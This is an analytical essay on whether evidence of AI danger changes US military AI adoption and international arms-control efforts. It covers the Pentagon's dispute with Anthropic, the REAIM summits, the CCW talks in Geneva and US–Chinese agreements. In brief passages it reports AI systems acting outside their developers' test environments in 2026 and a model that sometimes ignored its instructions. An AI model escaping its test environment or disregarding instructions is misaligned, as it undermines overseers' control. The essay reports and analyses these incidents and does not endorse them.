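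This sequence suggests that evidence of a dangerous ability raised demand for Mythos, but it doesn't prove it. The Pentagon had never entirely stopped wanting Anthropic's models. On 4 March, two days after he had described the company as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei to say that "we are very close here" on a contract. Judge Lin's order of 26 March had also removed part of the legal obstacle 12 days before the Mythos announcement. And Anthropic was actively offering the model, with briefings for officials and free help in securing critical software. (Critics suspect AI companies of using such warnings to win military business.)

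The timing also cannot show whether agencies responded to the danger or the usefulness of Mythos, because both came from the same skill. If Anthropic had announced only that Mythos sometimes ignored its instructions, agencies would have had no reason to compete for it. If it had announced a model that could find flaws but not exploit them, defenders might still have wanted it, while the NSA's attackers might have wanted it much less. The agencies' demand is therefore good evidence that officials respond to capability, including dangerous capability, but it gives little indication of how they would respond to a danger that brought no advantage.

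Officials' responses to the announcement also depended on their jobs. Those who defend or attack networks asked for access to the model, as the Army's cyber staff did after its exercise in April. The White House had to consider who else might get the model, and it imposed limits.

### After the incidents of July and August

In July and August 2026, AI systems acted outside their developers' test environments. These incidents were evidence of imperfect alignment and offered no obvious military benefit, so they came close to the missing test. Investigators could also examine the failures in detail, which they cannot do with forecasts about unbuilt systems.

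Public sources from the following weeks show little sign that the Pentagon slowed down. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), published on 11 September, reported officials' account of a fast-tracked move to other suppliers and early deployments of advanced models tuned for military use. The Pentagon's other news that month was that more people were using Maven and GenAI.mil. Commanders may have tightened their tests or cut agents off from outside networks without announcing it, because an announcement could reveal a weakness.

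Hegseth's memo helps explain why such incidents need not change policy. He had already conceded that alignment would be imperfect and judged delay to be the greater risk, so another example of misbehaviour does not contradict him. Challenging that judgement would require evidence that the expected harm was larger than he had assumed or that the risk from delay was smaller. An incident that does little damage provides neither, and officials might even take it as proof that the risk is tolerable.

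Congress had already asked for more attention to the danger in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI and other AI more advanced than any existing system, and a team to develop common standards for assessing the models that the department uses. These provisions require officials to gather information and write standards, but do not require them to delay a system that performs badly. That puts Congress closer to the practitioners who wanted better testing than to those who wanted a slower pace.

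### Contracts, data and habit

Warnings may matter less than the attention paid to them suggests. The Pentagon may instead adopt AI slowly because it buys slowly, keeps its data in separate systems and promotes people for following established methods. Paul Scharre, who helped write the first version of the autonomy directive, argued in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that data, computing power, talent and institutions would determine which countries lead in AI. He thought the United States was strong in the technology but had trouble getting it through its military bureaucracy. Steckler also looks for the barriers to military AI mainly inside the Pentagon.

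Hegseth's memo fits this explanation well. Much of it is about opening databases, hiring specialists, building data centres and speeding up contracts. He gave officials seven days to justify refusing a data request from the AI office. Only one sentence mentions alignment. If fear of AI had been the main thing slowing adoption, he would presumably have written more about that fear in a memo meant to speed adoption up. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael also thought the department had historically deployed too little AI and wanted rapid use of it throughout the workforce.

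Replicator gives stronger evidence, because its leaders had good reason to hurry. Hicks had named China as the rival and set a deadline, and her office backed the programme. Press reports at the August 2025 deadline put deliveries in the hundreds, not the promised thousands. Officials had ordered the drones because of what they had learned about China's strength, but that information did not solve the problems of manufacturing them and making software from different companies work together.

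GenAI.mil spread much faster. The portal opened in December 2025, and by September 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's personnel had used it. It gives people access to existing commercial models through a web page, so it needed no new factory and little training. Its faster spread probably had more to do with the easier task than with any change in how worried officials were about AI, although the portal also carried less risk than a fleet of armed drones.

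The removal of Claude is an even better test, because the order was to stop using AI. The president announced an immediate end to its use in February, but the Pentagon was still moving classified work off it in September. The 180 days set in the early March memo would have ended on about 2 September, but the department-wide deadline was later. If the Pentagon needs more than half a year to withdraw a product that its leaders have publicly condemned, slow adoption of other products is weak evidence of how much those leaders fear them.

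But bureaucratic delay and caution overlap. Many required safety reviews exist because someone once worried about an accident, and they delay projects just as missing signatures do. Officials may describe the same review as a barrier or a safeguard. Past warnings can therefore slow adoption long after people have stopped discussing them, and waiving a review can undo that effect without anyone arguing that the danger has passed.

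Bureaucracy explains the pace of these decisions better than their direction. It explains why Replicator ran late and why removing Claude took so long, but not why the Pentagon insisted on being able to use AI for lawful purposes without limits set by a supplier, or why officials wanted Mythos despite the ban. Those choices concerned control and advantage, and information about what AI could do was part of the argument over both.

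### What the documents reveal about motives

Judge Lin had internal emails, sworn declarations and the Pentagon's file on Anthropic, and she concluded that the government had acted to make an example of a critic. She relied partly on timing, since the public punishment came a day after Amodei's statement and before the formal risk memo. In the same dispute, the majority of the D.C. Circuit concluded that the government acted because of a contract term. The government could have had both motives. Hegseth may have wanted unrestricted use of Claude, resented the publicity and worried about depending on Anthropic, without being able to say exactly how much each mattered.

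Documents written to justify a decision are weak evidence of why someone made it. According to the district court, the Pentagon's file contained no finding that Anthropic was a supply chain risk until 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced that it was. He may have acted on unwritten concerns, or his staff may have looked for reasons afterwards. The reasons behind the January memo are also unclear because it has a classified annex, and intelligence about China may have shaped Hegseth's ranking of the risks without appearing in the public text.

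Public speeches are also a poor guide to officials' private estimates of risk. An official who put the chance of a serious AI accident at one in ten could still sign a memo that puts speed first if they feared defeat enough, and so could an official who thought there was almost no chance of one. Records of which tests the Barrier Removal Board waived, for which systems and over whose objections, would help show how officials judged the risk.

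## International attempts at restraint since 2023

If one government slows its military AI programme, its rivals may carry on. International limits could reduce that risk, and governments have discussed them at summits on responsible military AI, at the United Nations in Geneva, and in talks between the United States and China. If evidence of danger moves states towards limits, agreement should have become easier between 2023 and 2026, as AI grew more capable and armies used it in more wars.

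### Summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a document that governments could endorse without taking on legal obligations.

| Summit | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
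| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The A Coruña document was the first that neither superpower endorsed, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Only 35 of the 85 governments present signed it at the summit. Others joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, still well short of Seoul's total.

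The signatories accepted 20 principles. They affirmed that people remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. They would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". An expert commission linked to the summits had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks and a network of experts. RSIS found none of these proposals in the final document.

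The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. He told Reuters that the speed at which Russia and China were moving made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on using it responsibly (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

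Many governments refused to sign the document. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before, even without legal force. They may take voluntary promises seriously, or expect other states to turn them into obligations later. A prisoner's dilemma doesn't fully explain the refusals, because in that game a state loses by keeping a promise that its rival breaks, and a government could have signed this document without changing anything it did.

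Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitate. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, the war in Ukraine and disputes over regulating technology companies, and adds that the summit took place later than planned and lost momentum. The list of signatories doesn't clearly support any one of these explanations. Of the countries that border Russia, Poland and the Baltic states are not on the list, but Finland, Norway and Ukraine are. Japan and South Korea also signed, although they depend on American protection and had good reason not to annoy Washington.

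The American refusal is easier to explain, because the administration had changed and the evidence of danger had not weakened since Seoul. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents under President Biden. The Trump administration declined this one less than a month after Hegseth told commanders to worry more about delay than about imperfect alignment.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

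The talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could produce binding law. The convention is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each regulating a particular kind of weapon. Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies relied on them, and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

Most governments already favoured international action before the latest warnings. In November 2023, 164 countries voted in a UN committee for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Three years of new evidence could add few supporters to such a large majority, and it did not persuade the main opponents. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against its 2025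 successor.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted the convention's review conference in November 2026 to open negotiations on a binding protocol, to be drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed allowing two years. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that during the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

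The proposal grew weaker over the week. The table follows Løvold's (2026) account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Stage | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
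| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the last version on 21 November. Government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The experts' earlier instructions partly support that description. In 2021 the members asked them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). For 2024 to 2026 the members asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", which the experts agreed on in September 2026. The next task is the instrument itself. But the members took five years to move from discussing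 possible measures to ordering a draft, and the instrument may still be voluntary.

### How one state can stop the rest

Members of the convention decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. If, for illustration, each of the 128 parties independently had a 2% chance of rejecting a proposal, the chance that at least one would reject it would be about 92%. A warning that persuades nearly every government can therefore leave the result unchanged. Similarly, in Polborn's race model, the competitor with the loosest restraints determines the danger for everyone.

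Russia stopped the final attempt to open negotiations. Løvold reports that it refused the word "negotiate". It also reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but other accounts agree that Russia played the main role. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press account published by ABC News, describes advocates' complaints of obstruction "largely by Russia".

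The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold says it helped Russia weaken the text. It is not publicly known whether the United States would have used its own veto, which it did not need once Russia had refused. By then, supporters of a treaty had made most of their concessions in the hope of satisfying both countries.

Russia argues that existing law is enough. In a 2025 submission to the UN, it wrote that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on weapons that use AI, and that automation helps them hit the right targets in fast-moving combat. More evidence about accidents could in principle rebut the claim about accuracy, or strengthen it if autonomous weapons came to make fewer mistakes than human operators. *No New Rules Needed*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, reports that Russia also thinks each state should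 decide for itself how its people oversee such weapons, a position that no accident data would settle.

In 2023 the US State Department said that a treaty ban could hobble legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in countries that obeyed it (Breaking Defense, 2023). A reliable way to catch violators would answer much of this objection. At the experts' meeting in March 2026, US representatives also resisted fixed requirements for human control because these could constrain military operations, as Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. Inspections could not answer this second objection, since a limit that everyone obeyed would still constrain operations.

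Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one in another forum without the states that oppose it, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In 2024 Russia called moving the subject to another forum "counterproductive". Russia could not veto a separate treaty, but it could refuse to join, and the members might then regret their own restraint. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, without any new evidence that landmines were less dangerous to civilians.

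### Human control over nuclear weapons

Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached a much narrower agreement in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that states should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Four months earlier, China had suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

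The agreement required little change, since the United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. Commanders gain little by letting software decide on a nuclear attack, and a country that launched one by mistake could expect retaliation. If this is right, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither government has to trust the other. Nixon made the same judgment about biological weapons. Autonomous drones offer a larger advantage because they can keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links.

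The Lima statement excludes a kind of automation that a nuclear state might one day want if it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its commanders were dead, although most accounts say that officers in a bunker still had to take part.

The statement is also limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons and does not cover the software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A president with a few minutes to judge a false warning from an AI system would formally be in control but would have little chance to exercise judgment. The two governments did not agree to any inspections, so each has to take the other's word.

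In 2025 every nuclear-armed state, including the United States and China, voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes this to their reluctance to accept any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The United States and China could accept the Lima statement more easily than rules written by others because it largely described what each government already intended to do.

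### China's statements on racing and restraint

Chinese leaders have also called for faster progress. In its 2017 AI plan, the government called the technology a new focus of international competition and set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces.

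In December 2021, China submitted a paper to a review conference in Geneva urging countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. A country that thinks it is behind gives up little by making this appeal, but it also has a real interest in stopping the leader from pulling further ahead. The Pentagon's Replicator programme similarly combined haste with promises of responsible use.

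China also told the Geneva experts in 2022 that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its paper described these as lethal weapons that act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and may learn to behave in unexpected ways. A drone that its commander could switch off would apparently fall outside the ban. China could therefore support a treaty on these terms and keep most of the autonomous weapons an army would want.

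Some Chinese scholars reject the arms-race frame. In *Beyond the AI Race*, written at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao argues that it makes speed the priority, discourages countries from sharing information about risks, and leads officials to see even a rival's precautions as hostile. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic while trust is low, and recommends small steps such as technical exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Without such steps, officials could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack, and AI would leave them less time to find out which it was. Xiao does not speak for the Chinese government, but official policy soon resembled part of this advice.

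### US–Chinese talks in 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he told Trump that AI should remain "always under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account of the meeting (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails even as officials discussed them. Roytburg calls the officials' meeting the first US–Chinese dialogue on AI, but Biden's officials had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.

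The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called them the AI Dialogue. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the names differ because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" instead, so the American name doesn't show that the two sides discussed machines far more capable than people.

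These agreements followed weeks of growing calls for regulation and the summer's incidents, in which AI systems acted outside their test environments. Evidence of danger may well have helped bring the two governments together, though they also had trade and other disputes to discuss. They agreed on a way to exchange information, but neither gave up a weapon or accepted a limit on developing AI. The channel could still prevent a war if one government used it to ask whether a strange event was an accident and believed the answer.

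In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to the US government. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. Using a nuclear weapon is a major military decision, so the new statement supports the one from Lima, which neither government appears to have withdrawn.

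How much further it goes depends on what "major" means. If the word covered every lethal strike, Trump would have accepted in Shenzhen the kind of limit that American diplomats opposed in Geneva the same month. If it covers only decisions such as whether to start a war, both countries can keep building autonomous drones.

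## Objections to arms-race and existential-risk arguments

American officials kept describing AI as a race with China in 2026, even while they discussed its dangers with Chinese officials. Many researchers think this description is wrong, and some also object to warnings of human extinction. A critic may argue that either claim is false, that repeating it does harm, or that the people who repeat it profit from it. Each objection needs its own evidence, because a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and a false warning can still lead a government to test its weapons more carefully.

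*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares manifestos from three groups. One group warns that AGI could end in catastrophe and wants global containment. Accelerationists see regulation as a threat to innovation and to their country's position. Critical scholars think the most urgent harms, such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers, are already happening. The objections do not always follow these divisions. For example, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of the most advanced AI, is also a leading critic of the arms-race narrative.

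### Spending, speed and the definition of an arms race

Paul Scharre wrote in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "there is no AI arms race." He relied on a 1979 definition by Michael Wallace, under which two comparable rivals are in an arms race if each raises its military spending abnormally fast because of the other. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre considered that far too little to qualify as an arms race.

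In October 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share was still only about 1%. He saw the contest with China as one of adoption, in which finding the best uses for a technology matters more than having it first.

Scharre is right under Wallace's definition, but that definition excludes almost any contest over a cheap technology. If AI is 0.7% of a military budget, doubling it raises the total by only 0.7%. Two rivals could double their AI spending every year for three years without qualifying as being in an arms race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. (The request evidently covers fewer projects than Bloomberg Government counted.) US spending on AI, taken by itself, therefore grew at an arms-race pace, though from a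 low base, and American figures cannot show whether China's spending did the same.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a race needs a finish line, which AI lacks, and that leads in AI do not last. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy.

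A defence ministry could reply that a temporary lead, even one of six months, could be enough, because what matters in a war is who is ahead when it breaks out. That is a fair point, but it justifies haste only to the extent that a war is likely in those six months.

Scharre still considers the contest dangerous. He calls it a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. His main worry is an arms race in speed. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Each side might automate more of its forces to keep up, until commanders could no longer limit a war or end it. Automated trading has caused similar runaway reactions in financial markets. Exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war in this way.

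He also fears that armed forces in a hurry will neglect testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people in April 2000. But the programme manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, not on a foreign rival. Armed forces also cut corners for domestic reasons, so ending talk of a race would remove only one source of pressure.

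Commanders are also used to accidents, which caused nearly 32% of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. A warning that an AI system will sometimes kill people by mistake may therefore worry them less than it worries civilians.

### What China is trying to build

Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection concerns superintelligence rather than weapons in general. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They wrote that China's leaders mainly wanted AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports.

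Transformer's article, which draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds more recent evidence. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy never mentions AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for it. The government has not pooled the country's computing power to build AGI. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

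This is good evidence about China's public policy, but a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. Low spending may also reflect a shortage rather than a choice. Kwan Yee Ng, of an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, China might start racing once it had enough chips. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

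Neither article examines Chinese military AI. Xi promised in 2022 to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, and China can decline to race for superintelligence and still compete hard in drones and targeting software. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, likewise accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it is a decisive race for AGI. Evidence of Chinese drones therefore gives the Pentagon good reason to improve its defences against them, but it is a poor reason to excuse American developers of advanced models from safety tests.

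### How talk of a race could start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from those of describing AI development as one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race can cause one if leaders who hold the belief speed up and their rival takes this as hostility and speeds up too. Arbel and Tokson make the same argument, and add that a race gives laboratories that neglect safety an excuse.

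The first step has some experimental support, since Americans became more willing to build autonomous weapons after reading that rivals were doing so. Evidence for the other two is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. That is only one person's remark, but it illustrates how talk of a race could weaken caution in a rival country.

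A stronger test would be difficult because governments respond to each other's weapons and budgets as well as words. Transformer dates American fears to 2017, when China published its plan to lead in AI by 2030, so those fears did not arise from American talk alone.

Race talk can also weaken a country's own safety rules, whatever China does. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that, whether or not there is a race, giving up safety rules would make a country more secure only if a technical lead lasted, rules slowed innovation considerably, and the country were safer leading without safeguards. He rejects all three assumptions.

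Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, they are not worth a permanent loss of safety. But a government could see the narrow gap as a reason to hurry, because a rival so close behind might overtake it if it paused. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals who know they are close take the greatest risks.

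Abiri argues that rules do not slow innovation, citing in part environmental standards for cars, which he credits with creating Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD. This is weak evidence about weapons, because extra weapons testing does take time. He makes a stronger argument about security, that without safeguards the same models would be available to adversaries who want to spread disinformation or make biological weapons.

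Most of these rules apply to civilian companies, but they matter for military AI because the Pentagon buys those companies' models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, and military buyers could have used the results. Opponents warned on a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the veto does not show that the race argument decided the outcome.

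### Who profits from the race story

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. Transformer gives the example of Scale AI, whose head told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta has spent more than $85 million on a campaign against AI regulation, with advertisements that called such rules "pro-China legislation".

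In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". This story is more damaging than Scale AI's Pentagon contracts, because an official came to distrust a specific claim about a rival, whereas the Pentagon might have bought Scale AI's services anyway. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check such claims, but it does not show that they are false.

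Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The race argument therefore does not determine which policy a government will choose, but it may exclude policies that nobody can present as a way to beat China. Sacks described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

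The same people can also fear both catastrophe and China. Transformer reports that Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, helped establish the 2022 export controls. Some Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China's progress rather than everyone's. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the organisations that appear to have shaped this thinking. The article criticises their influence, so the shared funding does not seem to have biased it in their favour.

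### The case against delay

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it, made the best-known case for adopting military AI quickly in 2021. Responsible Statecraft quotes its warning that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation", which might have to face a modern adversary with outdated weapons. The argument depends on the assumptions that rivals will adopt AI whatever the United States does, that a war is reasonably likely, and that AI will make a large difference in it.

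The commission was right that delay does harm. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the soldiers who would have survived if a good weapon had arrived sooner, whereas investigators can count the people a faulty weapon kills.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system would save 500 lives in a war and that the chance of war in the coming year is 2%. Waiting a year would then lose 10 lives on average. If another year of testing would reduce the chance of an accident that kills 100 people from 20% to 5%, it would save 15 lives on average, so waiting is better. If the chance of war is 4%, waiting would lose 20 lives on average, so fielding the system now is better. Two officials who agree about the system's safety can therefore disagree about whether to test it for another year because they disagree about the likelihood of war.

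But the commission exaggerated when it wrote that delay pushes "all" of the risk onto the next generation. A rushed system endangers soldiers and civilians as soon as it enters service, and its faults may still affect the next generation. If advanced AI could escape human control, rushing also increases the risk to future people.

Rushing a program does not always save time. The V-22 was first used in combat in 2007, seven years after the crash that followed its shortened tests. The commission's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, later founded a company that makes AI attack drones. That is a reason to examine his assumptions about war and China carefully, though they could still be correct.

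### Extinction warnings and safety engineering

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction have made military AI less safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that engineers work to explicit limits on acceptable harm in other dangerous systems, such as nuclear plants and aircraft, but nobody has set such limits for AI. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own vaguer standards, citing a race with China and speculative catastrophes as justification. As a result, armed forces adopt systems that would not meet the older engineering limits.

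The established practice begins with a decision about how much risk to accept. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power, thought that experts should estimate a risk but society should decide whether to tolerate it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a much stricter target for designers.

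Engineers then work out how reliable each protective system must be to stay within the limit. Many industries use four safety integrity levels for this purpose.

| Safety integrity level | Chance that the system fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Testers check whether the system meets its specification and whether it does its job under realistic conditions. Finally, the developer writes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting.

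AI companies use some of the same words differently. They often judge a model's safety by whether it has dangerous abilities or might pursue goals its makers did not intend. They also rely on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a promise not to cause "large-scale catastrophe" means little without a definition of catastrophe and a numerical limit on acceptable risk. General tests are also weak evidence of how a model will perform a specific military task. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Israeli forces used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models are less accurate in Arabic.

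Khlaaf and Myers West want legislators, judges and civil society to agree on how much risk from AI is acceptable. Meanwhile, they want armed forces to keep their existing standards and test each system for its intended use. They also reject the idea that AI is safe enough once it makes fewer mistakes than an average person, because its mistakes are different and harder to predict. Most people in Rosendorf and colleagues' drone experiment, by contrast, treated fewer mistakes as a reason to accept AI.

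A fixed limit on failure rates would slow adoption considerably. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 10% of the time, testers need about 30 trials in a row without a failure. For a limit of 0.01%, they need about 30,000. Meeting the 30-day target in Hegseth's January 2026 memo would then require about 1,000 trials a day, most of them probably in simulations that may not resemble war. But a fixed limit would also make warnings harder to dismiss. If a system exceeded it, officials would have to reject the system or openly change the limit, whatever they thought about China.

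This testing method works poorly for the dangers of future AI that worry people most. Nobody can run 30,000 trials of a system that does not exist, or estimate the risk of extinction from past cases. Khlaaf and Myers West treat such dangers as speculation. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Governments could address both kinds of danger by using established testing for present systems and other precautions for future ones.

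The historical precedent is also weaker than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr's limits applied to civilian nuclear power. Before the first atomic test, no legislature decided what risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable, and Compton apparently chose the only limit on record himself.

The evidence for these objections shows that companies have changed the meaning of safety terms and that advocates of faster adoption cite China. It does not show that the Pentagon would have tested its systems more carefully if nobody had warned of extinction. Later events offer mixed evidence. In his memo, Hegseth told commanders to accept "imperfect alignment", which fits the concern that a vague standard is easy to set aside, but he justified this by the need for speed and did not mention extinction. Anthropic, which often warns of catastrophe from AI, refused to let the Pentagon use its model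 in lethal autonomous warfare because the model was not reliable enough, a reason that a traditional safety engineer might also have given.

Other critics say that distant dangers distract people from present ones. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that attention, resources and regulation increasingly go to hypothetical systems while automated weapons already threaten people's neighbourhoods. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people that tested part of this claim. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

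That is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract the public. Governments may be different, because a testing office with 20 specialists cannot assign all of them to both present and future systems. Researchers could look for such crowding out in budgets and staff numbers, which would be more informative than asking officials what worries them.

### Whether fear helps

Fear can lead governments to look for threats and to reward people who find them. Scharre told Rodriguez about VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system that was supposed to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the size of blood stocks and the movements of political leaders. KGB officers had an incentive to send reports, so they supplied bogus data. Soviet leaders who relied on the system could have mistaken reports that their own fear had encouraged for evidence about the United States.

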